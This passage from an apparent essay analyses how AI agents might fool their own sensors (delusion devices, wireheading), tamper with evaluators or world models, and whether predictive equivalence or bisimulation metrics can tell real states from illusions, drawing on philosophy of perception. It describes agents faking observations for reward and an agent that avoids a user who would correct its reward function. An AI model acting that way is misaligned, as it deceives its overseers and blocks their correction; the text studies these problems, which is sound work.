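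The agent may be imperfect and act partly at random, as long as its regret is low on average. The most demanding assumption is that the evaluation includes enough tests with large margins. Some of these must be likely to succeed and others likely to fail, because otherwise an agent could do well by always making the same bet. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this type can guarantee that an agent distinguishes states that its goals never test.

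The theorem can easily fail to cover a screen that is hard to remove. In one history, the agent has put a screen in front of an empty room. In another, it is looking at a real diamond. Both end with the reading "diamond". If each removal attempt works 1% of the time, the test "remove once, see 'diamond'" has probability 0.99 after the first history and 1 after the second. The same bet is right after both, so an agent that merges the two histories loses nothing on this test. The right bets differ only for tests with at least 69 attempts, and a margin of 0.25 after both histories requires at least 138.

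More informative bets can reveal smaller differences. Nayebi also considers an agent that chooses between betting on a test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Varying that chance gives an estimate of the test's probability of success, as implied by the agent's choices. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error of this estimate is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). If the agent has no regret, about 100 lotteries are needed to guarantee a typical error of at most 0.005. But an average regret of 0.1% allows a typical error of 0.045, more than four times the gap between 0.99 and 1.

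### How far a slow device is from reality

Predictive equivalence is all or nothing, which is awkward for learned models, because their probabilities are only estimates. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replace the yes-or-no relation of bisimulation with a distance. With the weights they suggest, the distance between states s and t is the largest value, over all actions, of

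(1 − γ) × (difference in reward) + γ × (distance between the next states).

The discount γ is a number below 1. If the next states are random, their distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move between states to turn one probability distribution into the other. The definition refers to itself, so the calculation starts with every distance at 0 and applies the formula repeatedly. After n rounds, the result is within γⁿ of the final distance. A difference that first appears after n steps can therefore add no more than γⁿ.

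To apply this to the room, let the reward be 1 when the sensor reads "diamond" and 0 otherwise. The real diamond and the openly empty room are at distance 1, the maximum. If γ is 0.95 and the agent needs 100 steps to unscrew a screen, the empty room behind it is at distance 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, from the real diamond. Ferns and colleagues suggest grouping states that lie within a chosen tolerance of each other. A tolerance of 0.01 would group the illusion with the real diamond.

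For a screen that comes off with probability p at each attempt, the distance works out as p/(1 − γ(1 − p)):

| Screen in front of the empty room | Distance from the real diamond, γ = 0.95 | Distance from the real diamond, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Comes off half the time | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Comes off 1% of the time | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Always takes 100 steps | 0.006 | 0.37 |
| Comes off one time in a million | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |

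The screen with a 1% chance of coming off at each attempt takes about 100 attempts to remove on average. But it is much further from reality than the screen that always takes 100 steps, because it may come off early.

Discounting makes sense for an agent that cares only about its readings, and less about later ones. Someone who wants a diamond has less reason to discount, because the diamond is missing from the first step and only the evidence of its absence arrives late. Making the reward depend on the diamond itself would remove the delay, but the distance would then reflect something the agent may not be able to observe.

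*Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) removes the discount by defining the distance through a game. A challenger picks one of the two states and an action meant to expose a difference. A matcher then picks an action in the other state and pairs up the random outcomes to keep the difference small. The challenger scores the difference in reward in each round, and the distance is the challenger's expected total score when both play as well as possible.

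In this game, late differences count in full, but the distance can be infinite. Once a screen comes off and reveals an empty room, the challenger scores 1 at every step forever, because the matcher can't bring the diamond back. Dropping the discount therefore brings back the all-or-nothing relation, since every removable screen, including the one that comes off one time in a million, is infinitely far from reality, and a welded screen is at distance 0.

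Zurek and colleagues show that the distance is finite if the matcher can always bring the two states together with some minimum probability within a fixed number of rounds. This would hold if, say, there were a 1% chance at each step that a caretaker cleared both rooms and refitted them identically. But then a slow screen would again be closer to reality than a quick one, because the caretaker might arrive before the slow screen came off.

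## Can the world model held before installation judge the illusion?

An agent that installs its own delusion device can first judge the plan using the world model and utility function it has before installation. This is *ex ante evaluation*. The agent predicts the latent states that would follow from the plan and scores them with its present utility function. What it would see or believe afterwards affects the score only if that utility function assigns value to it.

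Suppose the diamond room is empty and there is no screen. The agent has time for one action, and after that it can only look. "Work" makes a diamond with probability 0.6. "Install" puts up an irremovable screen that always shows a diamond. A state-based utility function gives 1 to a room that contains a diamond and 0 to any other room, so working is worth 0.6. The agent's model predicts an empty room behind the screen, so installing is worth 0 and the agent chooses to work.

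An agent whose observation-based utility function gives 1 for reading "diamond" would install the screen, because installing is worth 1 and working is still worth 0.6. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) proves a general version of this result. It assumes that manipulation is always available and always brings the full reward of 1, and that the expected reward from honest work never exceeds some limit below 1. Under these assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward does best by manipulating in every state.

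Both agents predict the same things, including that the screen would hide an empty room. They choose differently only because they score that room differently.

### Letting the present evaluator do the scoring

Ex ante evaluation also applies to plans for tampering with the evaluator. For example, a computer in the room might run a program that outputs 1 if there is a diamond and 0 if there isn't, and the designers might tell the agent to maximize its output. The agent could make a diamond, but rewriting the program to output 1 is more reliable.

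In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant consider building the evaluator into the agent as a black box, which could even punish attempts to modify it. They argue that an agent that understood its situation would still be motivated to take control of the box. The agent loses this motive if it runs the predicted outcome of each plan through the box as it is now, instead of predicting what the box will output. If the plan is to rewrite the program, the agent predicts an empty room and an altered program. The present program scores an empty room 0. The altered program would output 1, but the agent doesn't use that program to choose its plan.

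Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, called an agent that plans in this way an *observation-utility maximiser*. Its designers don't have to know the right utility function at the start, because the agent can keep a pool of candidate functions, each with a probability that depends on what it has observed so far.

The designers still have to specify what the agent should value. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an observation-utility maximiser whose goal is to satisfy people's preferences might give people a drug that makes them care only about taking the drug. The present evaluator measures whether preferences are satisfied, so it would rate this plan highly.

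An observation-utility maximiser may also have a reason to fool its own camera. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski imagines training a classifier on examples to recognise when a system has built a bridge. If the classifier works from camera images, the agent can satisfy it by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. Scoring the plan in advance doesn't help, because the predicted images show a bridge. The trainers can add failure examples of people putting televisions in front of cameras, but they can't anticipate every trick.

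Demski's alternative is a classifier that evaluates the state of the agent's learned world model. The model predicts that playing a video would lead to a state with a television and no bridge, so the classifier can reject the plan even if that trick is new. This approach is ex ante evaluation with a state-based utility function.

But the classifier, like the learner in the strawberry example, may pick out what its trainers labelled as bridge-building instead of bridge-building itself. More examples can't separate the two, because the trainers would have to give the same example both labels. Demski suggests asking people to classify examples set in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. This would work only if people understood the states of the agent's model.

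### Hibbard's agent and its reason to keep looking

*Model-based Utility Functions* works through the case of an agent that has a delusion device and leaves it off. Hibbard defines the agent's utility in two steps. In the first, the agent infers a model of its environment from its history h of actions and observations. It picks the model q with the highest value of P(h | q) × ρ(q), where P(h | q) is the probability of the history under that model and ρ(q) is a prior that favours short models. In the second, it computes utility from the chosen model:

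u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z).

The sum runs over z, the possible histories of the model's internal states. The agent works out how good each history would be and weights that value by the history's probability.

Hibbard got the idea from thinking about his dogs. He can't see them, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges them to be reasonably happy based on that belief.

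His example environment has three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is true if exactly one of the previous r and v was true, except that with probability 0.01 it takes the opposite value. The agent sees s and v but not r, and its actions don't affect any of the three. It also has a switch that replaces its readings of s and v with values it chooses, which serves as a delusion device. At each step the agent guesses the value of r, and it gets a utility of 1 if the guess matches and 0 otherwise.

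The agent has to learn its own model, so the designer can't refer to r by name. Instead, the utility function refers to "the variable that the agent doesn't observe", and the agent looks for a match in its model after a period of training. The model needs such a variable because the readings normally repeat a cycle of seven patterns, and two true-or-false variables can't produce a cycle that long. If the agent turns the device on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually continues as if nothing had interrupted it, so something behind the readings must track the position in the cycle.

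The agent provably leaves the device off. Its expected utility at each step is the probability that it guesses r correctly. With the device on, it gets no new information about s and v, so its later guesses become less accurate. Turning the device on has no offsetting benefit, because the utility function doesn't depend on the readings.

The rules also determine how much the information is worth. With the device off, the agent always knows r, because r is the value of s it saw one step earlier. Turning the device on for one step lowers the chance that its next guess is right to 99%. If the device stays on, the possible errors build up, and the chance falls to 96% after seven steps, 72% after 70 and 51% after 350.

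If s never took the opposite value, the agent could work out every later value of r once it had learned the model and seen the current position in the cycle. Hibbard acknowledges that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing by continuing to observe. It would then be indifferent to the device, and any small advantage, such as saving power on its sensors, would be enough to make it stop looking, though it would still guess r correctly.

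The agent in this example refuses the device only because it needs information. In the diamond room, the agent has another reason to refuse, because installing the screen uses up its one chance to make a diamond. An agent that had already made a permanent diamond would have neither reason, and a state-based utility function would not stop it from installing a screen.

In Hibbard's second example, the agent directly observes a variable that keeps its value for four steps and then changes at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 for predicting the variable correctly. It is right 87.5% of the time if it keeps watching and 50% of the time with the device on, so it keeps watching. The utility function refers to "the variable that the agent observes", which is separate from the reading. The agent's model needs this separate variable because the earlier value returns when the agent covers the reading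 for a step or two and then uncovers it.

### Does the agent have a reason to protect its model?

If utility depends on the agent's world model, changing the model can change what the agent pursues. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent whose reward function takes its belief state as input. One model might represent 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that gives reward according to the first number would encourage opposite behaviour under the two models, although nothing in the world had changed.

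The paper's claims 8 and 9 concern whether such an agent has an instrumental goal of influencing its model, that is, whether it would try to influence the model as a means to reward. Both assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the model, the agent might want to change it to impress them.

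Claim 8 is that an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its present model if it takes into account that its future self will choose actions using whatever model it has by then. Preserving the model would keep its future self pursuing the same things. This goal is only a possibility, because the causal diagrams behind the claim can rule out an instrumental goal but can't prove that one exists.

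Under Claim 9, an agent that plans as if its present model will guide all its future actions, even if that isn't true, has no instrumental goal to influence its future models. The claim also requires that the agent's plans don't treat those models as a source of information about the world.

An agent of the second kind won't tamper with its model to get more reward, but it may exploit a reward function that misreads its beliefs. If the beliefs represent the diamond and the reward function reads them correctly, a belief-based reward gives the same answer as a state-based one in the diamond room. Suppose the reward is the probability the agent assigns to there being a diamond. If the agent works and then looks, this probability will be 1 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%, averaging 0.6. If it installs the screen, it will remember doing so, and the probability will stay at 0. Evidence can't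 change the average in either case, because an agent that updates correctly expects its future probability to equal its present one, on average. Erasing the memory of the installation could change it, but an agent that scores the plan with its present model and memory doesn't count that change as a gain.

The answer depends on the reward being proportional to the probability. Suppose the reward is instead 1 whenever the agent thinks a diamond is more likely than not. An agent that works and then switches off its sensor will keep its probability at 0.6 and be certain to get the reward. If it looks, it will get the reward only 60% of the time, so it has a reason not to look. If the threshold were 95%, the agent would have to look to get any reward. Everitt and colleagues similarly suggest giving a reward only when it is clear that the task is complete, which encourages the agent to make its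 progress visible.

### When only predictive classes carry value

Now suppose the agent's utility function depends only on predictive classes. The real diamond and the empty room behind the irremovable screen are in the same class, so they have the same value, v. Let v be above 0 and the open empty room be worth 0. The agent installs the screen because installing leads to the shared class for certain and is worth v, while working leads there with probability 0.6 and is worth only 0.6v.

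| What the agent values | Work | Install | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading "diamond" | 0.6 | 1 | Install |
| A diamond in the room | 0.6 | 0 | Work |
| Predictive classes | 0.6v | v | Install |

Changing v doesn't help. The least-squares fit for a screen that never comes off gives v = 2/3, which makes installing worth 0.67 and working 0.4. If v were 0, the agent would have no reason to make a diamond, and if v were negative, it would rather leave the room as it is. With a positive v, even a more skilful agent would install the screen, because a 99% chance of making a diamond is worth 0.99v and installing is worth v.

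The agent judges the plan in advance and predicts every observation correctly, yet it still chooses the illusion. The smallest model that makes all the right predictions shows why. It has two states, one in which the sensor reads "diamond" from now on and one in which it reads "no diamond" until the agent acts. Working moves the room from the second state to the first 60% of the time, and installing a screen always does, so in this model installing a screen is a more reliable way to make a diamond.

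Ex ante evaluation therefore helps here only if the earlier model keeps distinctions that later predictions do not need. A learned model may not keep them. Hibbard's rule favours the shorter of two models that fit the history equally well, so an agent that had only experienced rooms like this one would probably learn the two-state model. If its utility function then depended on finding "the diamond" in that model, the best match would be a state that the screen also produces. Hibbard's examples avoid this problem because the agent can switch the device off again, and what it then sees depends on the hidden variables.

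Wider experience could preserve the distinction. An agent that has dealt with curtains, cupboards and removable screens needs rules for what happens to objects when they are out of sight. A model that applies those rules to the welded screen may be shorter than one that makes an exception for it. The model would then contain an empty room behind the screen, even though no future observation depended on the room. But the utility function would also have to use the distinction, and an agent that learned its goal from rewards might take the reward itself as the goal.

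The agent's memory can also preserve the distinction. A utility function over histories could give 1 for a "diamond" reading unless "install" appears earlier in the record. Working is then worth 0.6 and installing is worth 0, without any reference to latent states. Everitt and colleagues point out that some history-based reward function can always prevent this kind of tampering if a deterministic policy exists that reliably does the task. The simplest such function rewards the agent only for following that policy exactly, but programming the policy directly would usually be easier. A designer who lists forbidden actions instead has to know which actions create illusions. The list would also not help against a screen that someone else had put up.

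Suppose the agent isn't sure that the screen would be irremovable, and its utility function gives 0 to an empty room behind a removable screen. Installing the screen is then worth v times the probability that it can never come off, so the agent installs it if that probability is above 0.6. The agent also has a reason to choose the strongest glue available, since stronger glue raises that probability.

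### An earlier model may be a worse one

Ex ante evaluation gives an earlier self authority over a later self that may know more. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the usual formal picture, in which an agent updates its beliefs about the current state but keeps its world model fixed. It calls this "somewhat unrealistic", because real agents also learn by revising the model. Demski and Garrabrant have a similar worry about an agent that builds a more capable successor. They would like the original agent to keep giving feedback on what to value, but it doesn't know enough to do this well. One proposal they discuss is to make the original agent more capable while keeping its values.

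Everitt and colleagues show how an agent could protect a mistake in its reward function by using that same function to judge its plans. In one of their grid worlds, the designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user will correct the function if the agent walks past. An agent that scores plans with its present reward function, and foresees how a correction would change its behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks. If the agent ignores how the correction would affect its future choices, it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds. Claim 8 raises the same concern about world models, because an agent that wants to preserve its model may resist training that would improve it. Planning as if the model will never change removes this motive, but it also removes the agent's reason to protect its model from accidents.

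People face a similar conflict between their present and future selves. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard explains that he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he can predict that he would stop caring about his health and his wife, which both matter to him now. That seems like a good reason to refuse, but the same rule would tell someone who doesn't care about music to refuse lessons that would make them love it. A participant in the online discussion *value learners and wireheading* observes that we call such a refusal forward thinking when we approve of the past self's values, and self-sabotage when we favour the later selves.

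Treating the choice of model separately from the choice of plan can answer part of the objection. According to Hibbard, an agent has to look back at its history to recognise a better predictive model, because looking forward would mean using its existing model to judge the new one's predictions. Suppose the agent's model gives "work" a 60% chance of success and a rival model gives it 20%. If the agent has worked ten times and succeeded twice, this record is about 28 times as likely under the rival model, so the agent should probably switch. It can keep improving its model in this way until it decides whether to install the screen.

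The utility function then has to carry over to the new model. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski suggests retraining the classifier on the original examples whenever the model changes. The new classifier would agree with the old one about those examples, but it might disagree about a screen if no example included a screen.

Once the screen is up, the readings carry no information about the diamond. If a later model implies that the diamond is real, the agent may have forgotten that it put the screen up. Since the agent can't have seen any new evidence from behind the screen, the earlier model is based on better evidence about whether the diamond is real.

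The objection is stronger when the earlier model is wrong about the device itself. Suppose the agent's sensor is broken and always reads "no diamond", and an engineer offers to replace it. If the agent assumes, based on its model, that the old sensor works, it may mistake the new one for a delusion device and refuse it, even though the new sensor would have correctly shown whether the diamond was there.

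Hibbard accepts that his approach needs an accurate model, but he argues that agents with inaccurate models will have simpler and more serious failures than wireheading, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. But a mistake of that kind leads to false predictions, which testing could expose. If a model treats a room containing the real diamond and an empty room behind an irremovable screen as the same state, it makes no false predictions, so neither the agent nor anyone who checks only its predictions would find the fault.

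## Is a fact about the world more than what an agent would observe under each action?

Suppose a model treats a room with a real diamond and an empty room behind a welded screen as the same state. This is a fault only if the diamond's presence is something more than what the agent would observe under each action. Some philosophers have held that it is nothing more. On their view, "a diamond is in the room" means that people would have certain experiences if they looked at it, reached for it or tried to scratch it. If two rooms match in all of these experiences, they would say, the rooms can't differ in any fact about diamonds.

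### Objects as possible experiences

In 1878 Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, proposed that our whole conception of a thing is our conception of its practical effects. He considered a diamond that forms inside a cotton cushion and burns up before anything presses on it. At the time, he thought calling this diamond soft would be an odd use of words but not false. He later decided it was hard, because it would have resisted scratching if anyone had tried. Predictive equivalence depends on the later answer, since a prediction about an action holds whether or not the agent ever takes it.

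John Stuart Mill made a similar proposal in 1865, when he called material objects "permanent possibilities of sensation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception* illustrates this view, known as phenomenalism, with a brown table in a room that nobody has ever entered. For a phenomenalist, believing that the table is there means believing that anyone who had the experience of going to the room would also have the experience of seeing a brown table.

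The American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave action a larger part. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* (2007) sets out the version in his *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). A statement about an object entails an indefinitely large set of conditionals, and the whole set entails the statement. Each has the form

(S & A) → (h)E,

where S is what the person experiences now, A is the experience of acting in some way, E is an experience that would follow, and (h) means "in all probability". If a sheet of paper lies in front of me, then if I seemed to see it and seemed to pick it up and tear it, I would probably seem to see or feel torn paper. The arrow stands for a regular connection that people learn from experience, and it can hold even if nobody ever has S or does A.

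A test has nearly the same parts. The history contains S, the actions are A, the observations are E, and an exact probability replaces "in all probability". C. I. Lewis also thought that the idea of a reality that no experience could confirm or disconfirm, even in principle, is meaningless. But he took the connections between S, A and E to hold independently of anyone's mind, and he did not think that objects are just collections of experiences. *Lewis, Clarence Irving (1883–1964)*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, describes him as resisting phenomenalism and arguing for realism.

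### Numb fingers and broken sensors

Roderick Chisholm, a former doctoral student of C. I. Lewis, argued in *The Problem of Empiricism* (1948) that a statement about an object entails none of these conditionals. If a statement P entails T, then P together with any statement consistent with it also entails T. So we can show that P doesn't entail T by finding a statement that is consistent with P and, together with P, implies that T is false.

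"There is a doorknob in front of me" does not entail "if I seemed to see a doorknob and seemed to reach out and grasp it, I would probably feel something hard and round". If my fingertips were permanently numb, the doorknob would still be there, but I would feel nothing. Bolender (1998), in *Factual Phenomenalism*, gives the example of a red book under a strong blue light, which would probably not look red to someone who seemed to see a book.

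To repair the translation, the phenomenalist could start from a longer statement, such as "there is a doorknob in front of me and my fingers are not numb", but would then have to say purely in terms of experience what it means for fingers not to be numb. Bolender explains that this second translation is open to the same kind of counterexample, so it needs further conditions, which must also be translated.

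The same holds in the diamond room. "There is a diamond in the room" doesn't determine the predicted result of any test, because the sensor might be broken and read "no diamond" whatever the agent does. Predictions follow from the whole latent state, which includes the condition of the sensor.

C. I. Lewis replied in the same year that Chisholm had overlooked the words "in all probability". Something can be probable given P and improbable given P and a further fact. Suppose that 1% of sensors are broken and always read "no diamond", and the rest work perfectly. The chance that a sensor reads "diamond" is 0.99 given only that there is a diamond, and 0 given that the sensor is also broken. These probabilities are consistent, so the broken sensor doesn't refute the conditional.

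He was right about the logic, but the figure of 0.99 depends on how common broken sensors are, not on the diamond. In a building where 90% of the sensors are broken, the chance would be 0.1, and the conditional would be false even for a room that contains a diamond. If the conditional were part of what "there is a diamond in the room" means, the sentence could not be true in that building.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a similar difficulty whichever way it reads the reply. If people learn the conditionals from experience, they must already be able to tell when a doorknob is present and conditions are normal, which is the knowledge the conditionals were supposed to explain. If the conditionals are true by definition, the ones about numb fingers are as much a part of the meaning as the others, and the simple ones leave unstated the assumption that conditions are normal. W.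 V. Quine concluded that only whole theories, not single statements, have their own consequences for experience. C. I. Lewis refused to accept this, writing that if Chisholm were right, theories like Lewis's own would be "altogether indefensible" and only scepticism would be left.

### Comparing whole worlds

Predictive equivalence survives Chisholm's objection because it compares whole states. A latent state already includes the diamond, the sensor and the agent's fingers, so no further condition can be added.

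Bolender defends phenomenalism in much the same way, by giving up on translating statements one at a time. He claims that if two possible worlds have all the same truths about experience, including truths about which experiences would make others probable, they also have all the same physical truths. He argues that all the truths about experience are needed because later experiences can cast doubt on any earlier judgement. In his example, a voice from nowhere correctly predicts a series of absurd events, such as baby chicks with miniature umbrellas coming out of a crevice in the earth, and then announces that no physical object has ever existed. Someone who had experienced this should at least hesitate to insist that there used to be a telephone on the desk.

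A utility function over predictive classes needs only this weaker claim. "There is a diamond in the room" must have the same truth value in every state of a class, but it doesn't have to imply the result of any test. A counterexample must therefore be a pair of states with the same predictions, one with a diamond and one without. A single rigged object in an otherwise real world is enough to produce such a pair. Philosophers usually look for these pairs in total illusions, though O. K. Bouwsma, Hilary Putnam and David Chalmers have all questioned whether those would be illusions at all.

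### When testing changes the answer

C. B. Martin's *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994) provides the pattern for such an object. Many philosophers had assumed that a wire is live if and only if current would flow when a conductor touched it. *Minkish dispositions* describes Martin's counterexample, a dead wire connected to a machine he called an electro-fink. The machine detects when a conductor touches the wire and immediately makes the wire live. Current would therefore flow if a conductor touched the wire, even though the wire is dead until then. On a reverse cycle, the machine makes a live wire go dead at the first touch, so current would not flow even though the wire is live until then. The conditional is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the disposition, as Schrenk puts it in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (2010).

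David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, accepted the counterexample and defended it against the objection that no machine works instantly, so some current would flow before the machine acted. He replied that many effects take time to build up. A fast circuit breaker lets some current through but cuts it off before it can electrocute anyone, so a wire protected this way is a real case of a disposition that disappears when tested.

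David Lewis also imagined a sorcerer who is fond of a certain glass and has resolved to make it unbreakable the instant anything strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, but only because the sorcerer would intervene. It is an exact duplicate of other glasses from the same production line, which are all fragile, so Lewis concluded that it is fragile too.

His repair relies on the property that makes the glass fragile, such as a weakness in its structure. The glass is fragile if a blow and this property would together cause it to break, provided that the glass was struck and kept the property for long enough. Together, they must also include all of the glass's own properties that would help cause the break, which rules out a glass that would acquire part of its weakness only when struck. He rejected the simpler idea of keeping everything about the glass the same during the blow, because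 a glass that could not bend or vibrate would not break.

According to *In defence of causal bases* (2008), many philosophers regard this as the most promising answer to Martin, although *Minkish dispositions* argues that it also fails. Either way, it can't help someone who wants to define facts by tests. An agent can strike the sorcerer's glass, but it can't make the glass keep its weakness when struck, because the sorcerer will intervene. The repaired conditional is therefore about a property in the latent state, not about anything the agent could do and observe.

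Phenomenalists have a further reason not to adopt David Lewis's analysis, which applies only to dispositions that have a deeper basis. Pelczar (2019), in *Defending Phenomenalism*, holds that the possibilities of experience that make up the physical world have no such basis.

### Two rigged screens

Two invented devices do to a diamond what Martin's machine does to a wire. Each is a screen that shows the sensor a picture of a diamond and comes off at the first attempt.

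The *supplying screen* stands in front of an empty pedestal. When the agent removes it, a mechanism puts a real diamond on the pedestal before the sensor's next reading. The *destroying screen* stands in front of a real diamond, and its mechanism destroys the diamond as the agent removes the screen. The table gives the chance of reading "diamond" after each action for these screens and for ordinary ones.

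| Latent state | Is there a diamond now? | Look | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screen, diamond | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Supplying screen, no diamond | No | 1 | 1 |
| Destroying screen, diamond | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary screen, no diamond | No | 1 | 0 |

Longer tests add nothing, because looking changes nothing and the reading stays the same once a screen is off. The four states therefore form two predictive classes, each containing one room with a diamond and one without. Each room with a diamond gets the same value as a room without one, whatever values a designer gives the classes. If the four states count equally, the best weighted sum of predictions gives each of them 0.5.

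With the destroying screen, the sensor's readings are all correct, since it shows "diamond" while there is a diamond and "no diamond" once it has gone. The agent would go wrong only if it concluded that the pedestal had been empty all along. The fragile diamond caused the same confusion because an attempt to remove a screen could shatter it, but the destroying screen can cause that confusion with any diamond.

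The supplying screen may be as good as a diamond to someone who wants one for a ring, since a real diamond will be there whenever they go to get it. This argument is less convincing for Hibbard's dogs, which he believes are resting happily in the kitchen while he can't see them. If a machine produced happy dogs whenever he opened the kitchen door, he would never detect the deception, but for most of the day there would be no happy dogs.

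The merged classes also affect what an agent does. If it wants a diamond in the room and knows it faces a supplying screen, it should remove the screen at once, because that will create a diamond. But the room is in the same predictive class before and after the removal, so an agent that values classes has no reason to remove the screen.

### Would another test expose the rigging?

Pelczar discusses a world where a computer feeds experiences to brains in vats and a cloaking device hides all the equipment. He argues that this world still differs from ours in which experiences are possible, because the cloaking device could fail and someone could then see the vats. If a law of nature hides the vats instead, it is still true that people would see them without that law.

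Suppose the supplying screen fails to produce a diamond one time in a thousand. An agent that removes it would then see a diamond with probability 0.999, compared with 1 if there were a diamond behind an ordinary screen, so the two rooms are in different classes. But predictions still don't determine a room's value, as with the boxed coin that a spring would toss. An agent that knows it faces this supplying screen makes the same predictions as one that is 99.9% sure there is a diamond behind an ordinary screen, but the first should value its room at 0 and the second at 0.999.

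If the mechanism never fails, every test has the same probability in both rooms. Pelczar could still point out what people would see if it did fail. But a test specifies only the agent's actions, and making the mechanism fail is not one of them, so this answer has the same drawback as David Lewis's repair.

A more practical defence is to give the agent more actions. Weighing the pedestal would show whether it held a diamond, unless the builder had left dust weighing as much as a diamond there. The supplying screen could press the dust into a diamond and the destroying screen could crush the diamond into dust, so the scales would give the same reading with or without a diamond.

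Looking from the side is harder to defeat. A second camera that could see past the screen would show a diamond in the two rooms that have one and no diamond in the other two, which is the distinction the agent needs. The builder would have to make the mechanisms respond to this camera too, so that the supplying screen produced its diamond and the destroying screen crushed its own before the camera was in position. Similarly, in one case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Chisholm's argument, a table drops through a trap door before an observer can see it and comes back only after the observer has left.

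The agent could then leave a strip of film beside the pedestal and develop it later. The film would record what was there before the agent did anything to trigger the mechanism, so the builder would also have to forge the film. Each new kind of test requires more machinery, which may be visible, make a noise or arrive late. Adding tests is therefore a good defence against a device that somebody has to build and pay for, especially if the builder can't foresee which tests the agent will be able to run.

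But it depends on the agent having the right action. For any two rooms that differ in value, the agent must be able to do something whose result differs between them, and the mechanism must not react in time to erase the difference. An agent that can only look and remove has no such action for either rigged screen, even if a cheap second camera would expose both. Saying that a suitable action will always be available assumes that rooms that differ in value also differ in their predictions, which the rigged screens give reason to doubt.

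Mill and C. I. Lewis could make this assumption more easily, because they were not considering only the experiences of one observer with two actions. Someone standing beside the pedestal from the start would see that it was bare, so on Mill's view, as in common sense, the supplying screen hides an empty pedestal. A theory of objects that is plausible when based on the possible observations of all observers may be false when based only on the far fewer observations available to a machine with one camera and one gripper. To make the supplying screen a counterexample to Mill as well, its builder would have to deceive every possible observer in every position, including anyone who examined the mechanism.

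## What follows when no action could reveal the illusion?

A builder would have to replace most of the world to hide an empty pedestal from every possible observer. A perfect replacement would be an undetectable simulation, which by definition is in the same predictive class as the real world. A utility function over predictive classes must therefore value the two equally.

An agent's inability to detect the illusion is a fault only if the real world is better than the simulation. Some philosophers think people in a perfect simulation would be under no illusion, or at least not about ordinary things like flowers and tables.

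### Tom's flowers

Descartes imagined an evil genius that deceives him about everything outside his mind. O. K. Bouwsma made this into a story in his essay "Descartes' Evil Genius" (1949), and a blog post titled *Bouwsma* (2019) quotes its main passages. The genius first makes a world out of paper, but a young man named Tom discovers the deception because he can tell flowers from paper. The genius then makes a world out of nothing. It contains neither flowers nor Tom's girlfriend, Milly, but Tom goes on smelling flowers and kissing Milly just as before.

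Since Tom notices nothing, the genius has to tell him. He puts the flowers in front of a mirror and calls the reflection a "thin" illusion, which Tom can see but not touch. The flowers on the table are a "thick" illusion, which Tom can see, touch and smell. The genius knows they are an illusion because he detects nothing there with his extra sense, "cerpicio". Tom replies that the genius doesn't mean what people mean by "flowers" or "illusion". The genius has destroyed whatever he once detected with his extra sense, but what people call flowers are still on the table.

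The paper flowers and the reflection each fail some test that Tom can run. The thick illusion fails only a test that requires an action Tom can't take, so it is in the same predictive class as real flowers for Tom but not for the genius. In effect, Tom is claiming that his own classes are the ones that matter.

That is a good answer about flowers, but it is less convincing about Milly. If she had thoughts and feelings before the genius destroyed her, Tom can't bring them back by pointing out what he means by her name. Tom also learned the word "flowers" during the years he spent among the original flowers, before the genius replaced them.

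### Where a word gets its meaning

Hilary Putnam argued that what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* describes his best-known example. Oscar lives on Earth, where lakes contain H₂O. His double Toscar lives on Twin Earth, where the lakes contain XYZ, a different liquid that looks the same. Neither man knows any chemistry, and their bodies and brains don't differ in any relevant way. Yet Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O and Toscar's refers to XYZ, so each is right when he points at his own lake and calls it water.

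In 1981 Putnam applied this idea to a brain that has always been in a vat, attached to a computer that simulates a world. The brain's words are causally connected to processes in the computer, not to the laboratory outside. Its word "brain" therefore doesn't refer to the kind of thing in the vat, and if it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it is wrong. Putnam also suggested that many of its everyday beliefs may be true, because they are about processes in the computer.

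In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers (2003) thinks the first result is easy to avoid. The brain can ask whether it is "envatted", meaning that it exchanges inputs and outputs with an artificial simulation of a world, and the meaning of that word doesn't depend on which brains or vats the brain has encountered. He also doesn't think that causal connections are enough to make the everyday beliefs true. Chemists who talked about phlogiston, a substance they thought burning things gave off, had plenty of causal contact with fire, but "phlogiston" referred to nothing.

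Even if Putnam is right, his argument doesn't support valuing worlds by their predictive classes. A test covers only future actions and observations, but what a word refers to depends on what caused someone to use it in the past. Two people could have the same apparent memories and the same predictions for every test, yet "there is a diamond in this room" could be true when one of them says it and false when the other does.

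### A world made of bits

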